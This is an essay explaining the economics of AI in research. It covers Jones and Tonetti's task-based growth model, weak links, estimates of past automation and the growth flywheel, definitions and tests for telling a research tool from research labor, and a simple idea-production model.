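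*A Second Industrial Enlightenment* traces the argument to how developers train models. A computer can easily check a proof, so a model can practise on proofs and learn from its mistakes. There is no easy way to check an interpretation of a surprising result. When astronomers found that Mercury's orbit did not match Newton's theory, the data alone could not show whether there was a hidden planet or, as Einstein proposed, the theory was wrong. Kosmos, an AI research system, was right about 85 percent of the time when analysing data and 58 percent when interpreting its results together.

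This obstacle might outlast several generations of models, since more computing does not provide an easy way to check the work. But human scientists learn judgment from slow and unreliable feedback, so learning that way must be possible. The mathematician Daniel Litt, long a sceptic, wrote in February 2026 that he expected to lose his bet that AI would not produce a top-tier mathematics paper by 2030. He still doubted whether AI could invent a major new concept or ask the right question.

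Narayanan's version of the argument does not depend on any particular weakness of AI. He expects AI to take over every task that people understand well enough to specify, leaving them the "interstitial tasks," which are essential but hard to formalize. He predicts that even full automation of tasks in most cognitive jobs would cause no sudden change. This is plausible for systems that need a specification, but new employees start without a full description of their job and work out the rest. If AI learned to do the same, few interstitial tasks would be left for people.

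#### Tacit knowledge

Scientists know many things they cannot put into words, such as when a measurement looks wrong. In *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"* (2026), Timothy B. Lee argues that people constantly gain this tacit knowledge as they run experiments, whereas a language model mostly stops learning when its training ends. After that, it can only keep notes or hold a limited amount of text in its working memory. It may have absorbed much tacit knowledge from its training data, but it has no reliable way to gain more from the experiment it is working on.

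Lee says this reason rests directly on how today's models work. He thinks a solution may require a new design, or at least a thorough overhaul of the software around the models. Theahura suggests the cruder method of paying people to be recorded doing a task and training the next model on the recordings. That could transfer skills people already have. It would work less well at the frontier of a field, where no one has the skill yet, although a laboratory could also train later models on the results of its own experiments.

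#### Physical experiments

Much of science is limited by the pace of cells and animals. In biomedicine, breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and recruiting patients for a study can take years. These delays are a good reason to expect slower progress than the growth calculations imply. But they would hold up an AI researcher as much as a human one, so they give little support to the view that AI is a tool.

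Handling equipment is more likely to remain human work. In 1820, Hans Christian Ørsted noticed during a lecture that a compass needle moved near an electric current, and his experience with electrical equipment helped him see that this mattered. Better language models alone would not let AI do this work, because it also requires robots and sensors. But AI can reduce the number of experiments researchers need to do. Laboratories determined about 170,000 protein structures in the 50 years to 2020, and AI has now predicted more than 200 million. Researchers still have to make the proteins to test them, but they have a much better idea of which are worth making.

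#### The social side of science

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that human understanding is the point of much research. The mathematician William Thurston proved so many of the main theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, that others left the field, although plenty of interesting questions remained. Before long, few people understood it. AI could do the same to many fields by solving their famous problems, which would leave people little reason to learn the subject. This argument does not depend on how capable AI is, but it applies mainly to pure mathematics and similar fields. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in weather forecasting or making new materials, the result may matter more than the understanding. Research in those fields is also more likely to raise economic growth.

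The other social reason is accountability, since someone has to answer for a drug trial or a published result. Mounk objected in the interview that companies built around AI from the start might need much less human judgment than today's organizations do. Narayanan's September note shows that he wants to keep the human bottleneck because he thinks people need it to stay in control. He wants governments to regulate any closed loop in which AI develops its own successors. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), he and the economist Gabriel Unger argue that automation is only one direction in which people could develop AI. On this point, his forecast is partly a recommendation. If enough laboratories ignored it, people could lose these tasks despite having good reasons to keep them.

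## The case that computers and AI are the same process of automation

Jones and Tonetti's model divides work into tasks, and a machine can replace people completely in some tasks while making the people who do the rest more valuable. Computers did this when they took over arithmetic and typing, and AI is now doing it with parts of programming. On this view both technologies replace labor and assist it at the same time, whereas people who count AI as research labor and people who count it as a tool both assume that a technology has to be one or the other. What matters in the model is the automated share, the fraction of tasks that machines do.

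If this is right, premise 1 of the argument for AI is only partly true. Computers complemented researchers but also replaced them in some tasks, and AI differs only in how many tasks it takes over and how quickly. The history of computers is then useful evidence about AI, because it shows how fast machines have taken over tasks in the past. That evidence is still rough, because the paper's numbers changed a lot between January and March 2026 and may change again.

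### How the task model works

Within a single task, people and machines are perfect substitutes:

output of a task = ψₖ × K + ψₗ × L

K is the capital working on the task, L is the labor, and each ψ is the amount of the task that one unit of the input can do. A firm uses whichever is cheaper, so it automates the task once ψₖ/r is at least ψₗ/w, where r is the cost of renting a unit of capital and w is the wage. Suppose a person who earns $40 an hour can check ten records an hour, and a machine that rents for $500 an hour can check 100. The person costs $4 a record and the machine $5, so the firm uses the person. If the machine's rent falls to $400 an hour, the firm automates the task.

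The tasks then combine into total output with an elasticity of substitution σ below one. Leaving out the weights on different tasks, the formula is

Y = Z × (sum of Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) over all tasks)^(σ/(σ−1))

Yᵢ is the output of task i, and Z covers everything else that affects productivity, such as product quality. With σ below one, the exponent on Yᵢ is negative. A task with very large output therefore adds almost nothing to the sum, and the total depends on the tasks where output is still small, the weak links. Jones's example is the space shuttle Challenger, where the failure of one seal destroyed a vehicle full of working parts.

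The same AI system can be a tool for workers in one job and replace the workers in another. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, yet there are now more radiologists and they earn more. Jones explains that radiologists do more than read scans, so automating part of the job can raise the value of the rest. He expects Uber drivers to do worse, because AI could take over all of their tasks.

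In Jones and Tonetti's model, the list of tasks never changes, and an invention is a new procedure for an old task. Farmers, for example, first tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plow, and now with a tractor that steers by GPS. This assumption suits research fairly well, since scientists have always had to choose questions and analyse results. It suits work that did not exist before the machine, such as repairing computers, less well. Jones and Tonetti also tried a version with new kinds of goods and new tasks, and report that it gave many of the same predictions but was much more complex.

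### Whether a better computer augments capital or labor

Older growth models usually describe the whole economy with one equation, Y = F(B × K, A × L), where B is the productivity of capital (K) and A is the productivity of labor (L). Jones and Tonetti think it is unclear whether a better computer should raise B or A. It could be like owning two of the old computers, which would raise B, or like giving its user a longer working day, which would raise A. Many economists have counted better computers in B and measured the improvement from falling prices, but nothing in the equation favors that choice.

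In the task model, a better computer raises ψₖ in the tasks that computers already do, but it doesn't make people better at the tasks they do alone. Workers can still become more productive and earn more, because their tasks complement the computer's.

Handing another task to machines, by contrast, spreads the existing capital over more tasks, which lowers B, and concentrates the existing workers on fewer tasks, which raises A. In a simplified case where all the human tasks are alike, A is proportional to (1/(1 − β))^(1/(1−σ)), where β is the share of tasks that are automated. With σ at 0.3, if machines take over half of the tasks that people still do, A rises about 2.7-fold, even though no worker has become better at any task.

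US data show this pattern. Between 1950 and 2023, A grew by 2.3 percent a year in private business and B fell by 1.0 percent a year. Taken literally, these figures mean that capital became less productive for seven decades, which is hard to believe when the period covers the whole history of commercial computing. The task model offers a better explanation, which is that machines improved but also spread to many more tasks. In this model, a machine that replaces workers can appear in the statistics as an improvement in workers, so we can't tell from the aggregate figures whether computers were a tool or labor.

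### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti split the growth of TFP into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × gap

The gap is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people improve at theirs. The baseline is the improvement in people plus any growth in Z. For private business since 1950, Jones and Tonetti estimate a baseline of −0.1 percent a year, a gap of 3.6 percentage points and a capital share of 0.35, which together give TFP growth of about 1.2 percent a year. Nearly all of the growth came from machines improving faster than people did. Official TFP statistics leave out gains from better education, which helps explain the low figure for people. Jones and Tonetti also guess that today's graduates are not much better than those of 1950 at inverting a matrix without a computer.

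According to the paper, switching from people to machines adds nothing to productivity at the moment it happens, because a firm switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving. All else equal, a gap of 3.6 points a year halves the machine's cost relative to a worker's in about 20 years. Jones and Tonetti compare this to measuring how much new firms add to growth. Apple and Google added very little in their first year, so their measured contribution depends on whether one counts what they did later.

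A counterfactual that includes those later gains lets machines improve at the historical rate but never take over a task they were not already doing in 1950. This removes at least 87 percent of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023. The machines' old tasks become so cheap that capital's share of income falls almost to zero, compared with 42 percent in reality, and further improvement in those tasks adds little to growth. With σ at 0.1 instead of 0.3, the reduction in TFP growth is 57 percent. The same exercise for single industries, starting in 1987, removes half or more of TFP growth in software, retail trade and car making but only 20 percent in the computer industry.

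These figures support Jones's suggestion that inventions like the computer kept growth from slowing. But the exercise assumes that inventors would have improved the machines just as quickly even if firms could never have used them for anything new, which seems unlikely.

#### Measuring the automated share

The weakest part of the estimate is the automated share, which no statistical agency measures. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to work through the historical literature, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research mode instead. They had it list 100 to 150 essential tasks for an industry, all of which people could in principle do, and estimate how far machines had taken over each task in different years. By its estimates, the automated share for private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining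 human tasks each year.

In the January version, Jones and Tonetti themselves called this the key "weak link" in their results and said they planned to improve it. The March version still uses it. Its printed instructions to ChatGPT for the car industry include taking into account the fraction of farms that have automated each task, presumably a leftover from the agriculture version.

The result is very sensitive to this estimate. When Jones and Tonetti halve the automation rate, the gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and they report no figure for the corresponding loss of growth. Multiplying the 0.1 gap by the capital share of 0.35 gives a loss of at most 0.04 points a year, or about 3 percent of TFP growth. The method gives only a lower bound on the loss, so automation could still have mattered a great deal, but the method could no longer show it.

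The direction of the bounds also depends on the assumption that firms tend to automate tasks where labor costs are high. Jones and Tonetti defend it with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess, tend to be easy for machines, while tasks people find easy, such as walking and seeing, tend to be hard for them. If firms have often automated cheap and easy tasks first, automation's share of past growth could be smaller than Jones and Tonetti estimate.

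The headline figure has also changed. Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 slides, *Past Automation and Future AI*, used σ = 0.5 and put the loss at 134 percent, which would mean that TFP would have fallen without new automation. Their robustness checks ranged from 45 to 284 percent. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future*, a summary of their February talk, reports that automation accounts for "around half" of past growth. It seems safer to conclude that automation was a large part of growth than to rely on any of these numbers.

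### Why they set the elasticity low

The choice of σ = 0.3 comes partly from estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor. In a 2022 review of such studies, Gechert and colleagues argued for an average of 0.3, while Oberfield and Raval found values between 0.5 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat estimates of this kind as an upper limit on σ, the elasticity between tasks. When wages rise, a firm can buy more machines for the tasks that machines already do, and it can also give machines new tasks. The capital-labor elasticity includes both responses, while σ includes only the first.

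The other evidence is computers' share of the income of US private business. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the late 1990s but has since fallen to about 3.0 percent, although the amount of computing power has grown enormously. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew, as one would expect with an elasticity below one. If cheap computing could easily have replaced other inputs, firms would have bought so much more of it that its share of income rose.

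This is good evidence about computers but weaker evidence about AI. In the model, a machine loses income share when it gets better at its old tasks and gains share when it takes over new ones. The fall in computers' share since 2000 suggests that they improved at old tasks faster than they took over new ones. An AI system that kept taking over new tasks might gain share, even if σ were just as low.

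### What perfecting some tasks would add

A simple formula shows how strongly weak links limit the gains. Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at a group of tasks that now accounts for a share s of all costs. Those tasks drop out of the sum in the production function, and output rises by the factor

gain = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy. With σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti also consider a much larger case, in which AI does all cognitive work. About two-thirds of income goes to labor, and they assume half of that pays for cognitive tasks, so s is one-third. With σ at 0.3, the gain is 1.5 to the power 0.43, or about 19 percent (the paper gives 18).

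The table gives the gain as a multiple of current output for three values of σ.

| Share of costs that machines perfect | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One-third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95 percent | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

These gains happen only once, however long they take. At σ = 0.3, even perfect machines for 95 percent of the economy would raise output to less than four times its starting level. The result in the last row depends heavily on the elasticity σ, and its estimates come from economies in which no one had come close to perfecting 95 percent of tasks.

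The formula also holds the output of all other tasks constant, so the people who used to do cognitive work add nothing once AI replaces them. In practice many would find other jobs. If they all moved to the tasks that people still did, and were as good at them as the existing workers, the number of people doing those tasks would double. With σ at 0.3 and the amount of capital unchanged, output would then rise by about 48 percent instead of 19. Not everyone could switch that easily, so the true figure is probably between the two. Both gains are large, but much smaller than one might expect from free and unlimited thinking.

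The calculation also leaves out research. Much of the case for AI as research labor is that cognitive work produces ideas, which raise productivity in other tasks. Jones and Tonetti add this effect in their simulations.

### Two simulations of the future

In the simulations, new ideas make machines more productive, so firms automate more tasks and output rises. A fixed share of output pays for research, which produces more ideas. Jones and Tonetti call this loop a flywheel. The loop is slowed because ideas get harder to find. Each time the stock of ideas doubles, keeping it growing at the same rate takes eight times as much research. They assume people improve at their tasks by 0.5 percent a year, a figure they chose by introspection to fit the low values in their historical estimates.

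They ran the model with machines improving at two different speeds relative to people.

| | AI continues past patterns | AI breaks with the past |
|---|---|---|
| Model for the pace of improvement | All private business | The computer industry |
| Gap between machines and people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth | 2.5 percent a year by 2075 | Over 6 percent by 2030, nearly 10 percent by 2040 |
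| Income per person | 13 percent above trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Each simulation also has three possible endings: machines eventually do every task, people keep about 3 percent of tasks forever, or the human share shrinks toward zero without reaching it. Jones and Tonetti suggest that comforting a confused patient with dementia or running a kindergarten class will stay with people for at least several decades. If some essential tasks never pass to machines, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. But if AI continues past patterns, the three endings are almost impossible to tell apart for the next 75 years, so knowing whether AI will one day do everything would help us very little in predicting growth in our lifetimes.

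Infinite income is a sign that the model no longer applies, so the useful result is that growth becomes extremely fast by then. The simulations start in 2020, and growth in the faster one is already 4.2 percent at the start, a rate the US has not sustained. It is therefore safer to read the 2060 date as an explosion about 40 years after such a break from past growth begins. In newer runs that Jones presented in May 2026, the slower simulation hardly changed, while growth in the faster one reached 13 percent by 2040.

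Part of the acceleration in the slower simulation does not come from automation. To match the historical record, Jones and Tonetti set the growth of Z at −0.6 percent a year, then let it fade slowly to zero. A complete fade would by itself add 0.6 percentage points to growth, slightly more than the rise from 2.0 to 2.5 percent. Without the fade, continuing past patterns would produce even less change from business as usual.

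### What decides whether growth explodes

The paper sums up the strength of the flywheel in one number, Φ. If Φ is above one, each round of the loop is stronger than the last and growth explodes. If it is below one, growth settles at a steady rate. Jones and Tonetti give an approximation:

Φ ≈ (people's improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth of total output

If people improve by 0.5 percent a year, machines take over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks, σ is 0.3 and output grows by 3 percent, Φ is about 0.98. The exact calculation gives 0.95. Growth would then eventually settle at 19 percent a year, but it would still be below 3 percent after half a century.

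This is very close to the threshold. The table applies the approximation to other values.

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 percent (half the ChatGPT estimate) | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 1.7 percent (private business) | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.30 |
| 4 percent (the computer industry) | 1.65 | 2.07 | 2.83 |

In the middle column, Φ reaches one at an automation rate of 1.75 percent, and ChatGPT's historical estimates are too imprecise to distinguish that rate from 1.7 percent. The draft gives capital's long-run share of income as 0.36, but its formula gives 0.41 with the stated parameters. Using 0.41 would raise Φ to about 1.13.

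An explosion can still be far off after the threshold is crossed, though. In Jones and Tonetti's January slides, Φ was 1.40, and a rough calculation still put the explosion 178 years away. The same calculation for the computer-industry case gives about 23 years, and the full simulation gives about 40. The date depends mainly on how fast the feedback loop is already running, so the automation rate is the most important number in the dispute.

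### Whether the model makes growth too slow

Critics think Jones and Tonetti assume too low an elasticity and too slow a pace of automation. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, a March 2026 blog post, calls the accounting of past growth reasonable but finds nothing specific to AI in the model. The model's parts would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago, and its numbers come from decades in which AI did very little.

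One objection in the post is that the model assumes every new idea improves machines in a fixed pattern across tasks, while real firms have strong reasons to aim their research at bottlenecks, which would remove weak links sooner. Jones similarly notes that weak links are scarce and therefore earn high returns, and a company that automated one would collect some of those returns. But some bottlenecks remain despite long efforts to remove them, and the incentive alone does not show that AI can.

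The post also objects that the model cannot represent AI improving itself. In the model, all ideas form a single stock, and research uses the same mix of people and machines as the rest of the economy. It therefore cannot include a system like Eth and Davidson's ASARA, which would automate AI research while leaving other work to people. This is a serious gap for anyone interested in science, because the automated share of research could rise much faster than the automated share of the economy. Weak links would still slow the effect on growth, since the new ideas would have to improve machines for tasks outside research.

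Another suggestion is to add "digital workers" to each task, with their own productivity and investment. This term has the same form as the one for capital, since digital workers are also an input that people can build and that can do the whole task. It would make machine productivity rise faster at tasks that people now do. In this model, whether AI is called a worker or capital matters less than how quickly it improves at those tasks.

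The post questions two other assumptions. AI may make it easier for scientists to find and combine earlier work, which would slow the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If each doubling of the stock of ideas made further growth four times as hard instead of eight, and nothing else changed, Φ for private business would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4. The post describes the evidence for such a change as still anecdotal. It also questions whether people and machines are perfect substitutes within a task, because many people work with AI on the same task. Better AI would then make people more productive at the bottlenecks, and growth would depend less on replacing people.

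The computer-industry simulation partly addresses the complaint about speed. The January version had a single calibration, and the March version, which appeared less than three weeks after the post, added one with faster automation. Jones and Tonetti regard their two cases as extremes and expect something in between. They emphasise that the explosion takes decades even in the faster case, because the essential tasks that people still do limit output until machines take over the last of them. They do not reply to the points about directed research or self-improving AI.

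Jones also points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 race for driverless vehicles organized by the US defense research agency DARPA. He nonetheless expects AI to change the world between 2015 and 2045 much more than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. The example of cars is evidence that physical and dangerous work is automated slowly, but it is weaker evidence about research done entirely on computers.

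## How to tell a research tool from research labor

In the task model it matters little whether AI counts as a worker or as capital, but the argument about computers depends on the difference. In a related distinction, economists say a machine automates a task when it does the task instead of a person, and augments people when it makes them more productive at tasks they still do. Many machines do both. For example, an AI system that writes a laboratory's analysis code automates the coding and augments the scientist who wanted the results.

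*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) about automating AI research. Short of full automation, the report does not cleanly distinguish AI that assists researchers from AI that replaces them, because people and AI mix their contributions in complicated ways. That is reasonable for a report on how fast AI is improving, but it leaves open whether the supply of researchers has grown.

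### Substitutes for some people, complements to others

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson says that AI augments people when it lets them do things they never could before. They then remain indispensable and can insist on a share of the gains. When AI copies what people already do, it substitutes for them and they lose bargaining power. The "trap" is an economy in which they have no way to recover that power. He argues that augmentation has mattered far more over the past two centuries. His evidence is that the market price of an hour's work has risen more than tenfold since 1820.

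Jones and Tonetti attribute most productivity growth since 1950 to automation, but in their model automating one task can also raise the value of people's remaining work.

Brynjolfsson also argues that augmentation creates more value than automation. He imagines machines taking over every job in ancient Greece, such as herding sheep, making pots and bleeding the sick. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure but nothing like modern health or living standards, because most of the value created since then came from new goods. His list of jobs leaves out invention. If the machines had also taken over the Greeks' research, they might have produced some of those new goods, so the argument applies better to production than to research.

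Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, reply to Brynjolfsson that automating one person's skill can augment many others. In their model, a product needs two tasks, and output equals the smaller of the two amounts done:

Y = min(y₁, y₂)

Suppose that task 1 is programming, which only skilled workers can do well, and task 2 is collecting samples, which anyone can do. One of three workers can program, and each works two hours. Before AI, the programmer does both tasks and produces one unit, and she can bargain for a wage between 0.6 and 1. The other two earn 0.6 elsewhere.

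Now suppose an AI system can do the programming at a cost of 0.4 per unit of output, but dividing a project between person and machine wastes 30 percent of the work. Each of the three can spend both hours collecting samples and produce 1.4 units. Each then pays 0.56 for the AI and keeps 0.84. The two who could not program earn more than before, since the AI complements their skill. It substitutes for the programmer's skill, and she earns less if she had bargained for a wage above 0.84.

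The result depends on the scarce skill having kept some people out. If all the workers were programmers, adopting the AI could lower their pay. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb also concede that the owners of AI might keep most of the gains.

When AI takes over a research task in a university, the person who loses it is often junior. An agent that cleans data and runs regressions does what a professor pays a research assistant to do, so it substitutes for the assistant and complements the professor. But for a field biologist who never learned to program, the same agent removes a barrier, as in the model. Output in the model's example rises from 1 to 4.2 units because two more people can take part, although the AI cannot do the whole job. AI could therefore enlarge the otherwise fixed pool of researchers even if it is only a tool.

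### Five candidate definitions

A workable definition should count a new doctoral student as research labor and a 1960s mainframe computer as research capital. It should also help classify an AI agent that does 95 percent of a project and needs a person for the rest. Such an agent resembles labor because it does most of the tasks, but it also resembles a tool because it can't finish the project alone. None of the usual definitions handles all three cases well.

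One definition is based on autonomy, meaning who starts and steers the work. The most detailed version is _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. It lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and rates how far current systems automate each one, from 0 to 5. At 2, AI assists and a person drives the work. At 3, AI does large parts under close direction. At 4, it leads and a person supervises, and at 5 it works with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective.

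The scale describes well how a task passes gradually from people to machines, but it measures supervision, and human researchers are supervised too. A doctoral student whose supervisor chooses the question and corrects the work would score about 3. An AI system's autonomy also depends on how much the laboratory allows. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest that companies list the actions their AI systems may take without approval. They warn that such a list may not match practice, since human approval can be a formality.

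Another definition uses task length, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a system completes in half of its attempts. By this standard a mainframe would be an outstanding researcher, because it finished calculations that would have taken a person months. Length is also a poor guide to how hard a task is to organise. One comment on the Alignment Forum post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* attributes success on very long programming tasks partly to how easily they can be split into pieces for workers with little context. Epoch AI similarly contrasts fine-tuning a small model with coordinating five projects that have no clear criterion for success. The measure is also near its limit. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview worked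 for "at least" 16 hours.

The share of tasks that AI does is closer to what the growth models use, but it depends on how one divides the work. If a project has 20 tasks and AI does 19, the share is 95 percent. If someone splits the remaining task into five, the share falls to 79 percent, although the work is the same. Epoch AI split a task whenever its parts would plausibly be automated at very different times, which is sensible but requires a forecast. Some tasks may also disappear, since AI systems might not need to write memos to one another, and people may take on new tasks as AI does the old ones. Toner and colleagues call the latter the "expanding pie" model, in which AI research can advance very fast while people remain central to it.

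A large uplift, the factor by which AI speeds people up, does not show whether AI is capital or labor, since the mainframe gave its users an enormous uplift in calculation and a good student gives a professor some uplift too. Uplift is also hard to measure. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers may fail to report the gain from automating a task once they no longer think of it as part of their job. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that a staff survey on model use provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions. Uplift also stops being meaningful when it matters most, because output per hour of human work goes to infinity as the hours fall to zero.

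The strictest definition is full replacement at comparable cost, and Eth and Davidson's ASARA meets most of it. This definition correctly classes the mainframe as a tool, but it fails to count the student as labor, because a student cannot replace a professor. It would also have missed most of the automation that has already happened. Brynjolfsson and two co-authors examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task, though it could do some tasks in many of them. A great deal can also change before full replacement, and METR criticised Anthropic's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI research speeds up substantially before it is fully automated. Even an AI that does all of a job's listed tasks may not replace the worker. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher forecast when AI would do several of his tasks well enough for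 him to use the results, and added that this did not mean he expected to lose his job.

### Three tests

Since these definitions describe the AI system or its relationship with its users, another approach is to ask what happens to research when the amount of AI or human work changes. Three tests do this:

1. Fixed hours: keep human hours constant and add AI. If output keeps rising in proportion, the AI is acting as labor.
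2. Removal: take the researchers away and see how much output remains.
3. Pay and hiring: see whether laboratories hire more researchers and pay them more, or fewer and less.

A hypothetical laboratory has ten researchers who each work 40 hours a week. A project takes 400 hours, so they finish one a week. An AI agent can do 380 of those hours, or 95 percent, for $2,000 a project, and it can handle one project a week. People still have to spend the other 20 hours choosing the question and judging the result.

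#### Fixed hours

With ten agents, the laboratory finishes 10.5 projects a week. The agents do most of the work on ten of them, which still need 200 human hours, and the researchers use their other 200 hours to do half a project themselves. Output rises steadily until 20 agents are helping to finish 20 projects a week. Every human hour then goes into tasks that AI cannot do, so adding more agents does not raise output. The table also includes agents that can do 99 and 100 percent of a project.

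| Share of a project the agent can do | Projects a week with 10 agents | With 100 agents | With 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 10.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 99 percent | 10.9 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 percent | 11 | 101 | 10,001 |

The result of the test depends on how many AI agents the laboratory tries. With ten, the 95 percent system looks like extra staff, but with 100 it looks like an instrument the laboratory has too many of. Real laboratories may reach that surplus quite early. Anthropic found that human code review became the bottleneck as its model Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

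#### Removal

Without people to choose the questions and judge the results, the laboratory finishes no projects. By this test, an agent that does 95 or even 99 percent of a project is as much a tool as a microscope is.

Chan and colleagues propose trials that would come close to this test by giving the same research tasks to people alone, to AI alone and to teams of both. If AI alone did better than the teams, that would suggest it could take over more of the work. But whoever writes the tasks has already decided what is worth studying, which is part of the 20 hours, so such a trial can make AI look more independent than it is.

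A fair comparison removes the researchers and leaves everyone else in place. Human researchers also depend on electricians and chip factories, and nobody concludes that this makes them tools. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra discusses "self-sufficient" AI, which could keep going without any people, and asks how many people a weaker version would need and how expert they would have to be. Chan and colleagues mention a measure by Trammell of how far a process could run without human labor anywhere in its supply chain. Those questions matter for other purposes, but they are too demanding here.

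#### Pay and hiring

If researchers earn $60 an hour, a project used to cost $24,000. It now costs $3,200, of which $2,000 pays for the agent and $1,200 for people. Hiring depends on how many projects funders want at the lower price. If they want five a week, the laboratory needs 100 human hours and can keep only two or three of its ten researchers. If they want 40, it needs 800 hours and must hire ten more. The agent is the same in both cases, so the result of this test depends on demand for research as much as on the AI.

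The outcome also depends on who can do the remaining work. The example so far assumes that any of the ten people can. If only the professor can choose questions and judge results, her 40 hours limit the laboratory to two projects a week. Her time becomes more valuable while the nine assistants have almost nothing to do, so both sides could cite the laboratory as evidence.

Hiring is easier to observe than the other two outcomes, but it may be a late or misleading signal. Chan and colleagues expect human work to become more valuable before full automation, so the number of researchers could stay high or rise as long as some tasks need them. Toner and colleagues suggest watching the mix of jobs, because a company that lays off junior engineers and hires research scientists may expect to automate the engineering soon. They add that if AI takes over quickly, companies might sideline their researchers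 before hiring changes.

Another proposed measure is the capital share, the percentage of AI research spending that goes to computing. It should rise as AI replaces people, but it also rises when a company trains larger models or when chips become more expensive. Chan and colleagues recommend combining it with data on how companies use their chips. That would help separate the computing that runs AI researchers from the computing that runs experiments, a distinction also found in the growth papers.

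### A difference of degree or of kind

The three tests give the same answer at the extremes. The mainframe was a tool by all three: laboratories soon ran into limits when they added more computing, it produced nothing without researchers, and it made their remaining work more valuable. An agent that could do all 400 hours of work for $2,000 would count as labor on the first two tests. It would also count as labor on the third, because people competing for the same work could not charge much more than its $5 an hour. The tests give different answers for the systems in between, as one would expect if the distinction is a matter of degree.

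The table supports this reading when AI is scarce. With ten agents, there is little difference between a system that does 95 percent of a project and one that does everything. This also helps explain why the CSET workshop could not settle its main dispute, which was whether AI research would speed up rapidly or level off. Toner and colleagues concluded that if no major bottleneck has appeared, it is hard to tell whether none exists or whether one has not started to matter yet, and a laboratory with ten agents would have the same difficulty.

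The case for a difference in kind comes from the last column of the table. With 10,000 agents, the system that does 99 percent of the work produces 100 projects a week, and the one that does everything produces about 100 times as many, because the first still needs a person for part of the work. Once no part needs a person, AI becomes what Erdil and Besiroglu describe, a substitute for labor that can be accumulated. People also lose the indispensable role that Brynjolfsson thinks protects their bargaining power.

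The argument is correct, but it applies only if no essential task needs a person and AI is plentiful enough for this to matter. The distinction between tools and labor is therefore a matter of degree, with a possible threshold where both conditions are met. Premise 3 is true in a limited sense well before that threshold. An agent that does 95 percent of every project can make ten researchers as productive as 200. By the earlier formula, that twentyfold rise would eventually multiply TFP by about 2.6, and a hundredfold rise by about 4.4.

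These are one-time gains only if the human share stops falling. Suppose the human hours needed for each project halve every year but never reach zero. With enough agents, the same ten researchers would double their output every year. The laboratory would still fail the removal test, yet its output would grow as if it kept hiring. How fast the remaining human work shrinks may therefore matter more for forecasting research output than whether it ever disappears.

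## What growth models predict when machines do research

The laboratory in the three tests could hire as many agents as it liked. In a whole economy, someone has to build the machines that run the agents, and research helps pay for those machines by raising output. Growth models include this feedback. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, uses a growth model to examine what happens when machines take over a rising share of research tasks. The paper starts from the economists' own work, where machines already help type and distribute papers, obtain data, order supplies and solve equations, and treats AI as the next stage of the same process.

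A smaller model gives most of their results and is easier to follow.

### A simple model

The model has an equation each for output, research input and new ideas:

Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

S = K^b × L^(1−b)

dA/dt = S^λ × A^(1−φ)

A is the stock of ideas, K is capital and L is the number of people, which grows at a rate n. The exponent a is capital's weight in ordinary production. The exponent b is its weight in research, roughly the share of research tasks that machines do. Dividing the third equation by A gives a growth rate of S^λ × A^(−φ), which is the version of the idea production function that Erdil and Besiroglu use, so φ still measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. (Many papers put a single exponent on A in the third equation and call that φ. A φ of 3 here is −2 in those papers.)

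Writing g for a growth rate, the steady growth of ideas follows in five steps:

1. Ideas grow at a steady rate only if S^λ rises exactly as fast as A^φ, so λ × gS = φ × gA.
2. The research input grows with both of its parts, so gS = b × gK + (1 − b) × n.
3. If the economy invests a constant share of its output, capital ends up growing as fast as output. Then gK = gA + a × gK + (1 − a) × n, which gives gK = n + gA/(1 − a).
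4. Putting step 3 into step 2 gives gS = n + b × gA/(1 − a).
5. Putting step 4 into step 1 and solving for gA gives the result:

gA = λ × n / (φ − λ × b/(1 − a))

The term after the minus sign represents the feedback loop. Ideas raise output, output buys capital, and capital does research in proportion to b. If the loop is strong enough to bring the denominator to zero, growth has no steady rate and keeps rising.

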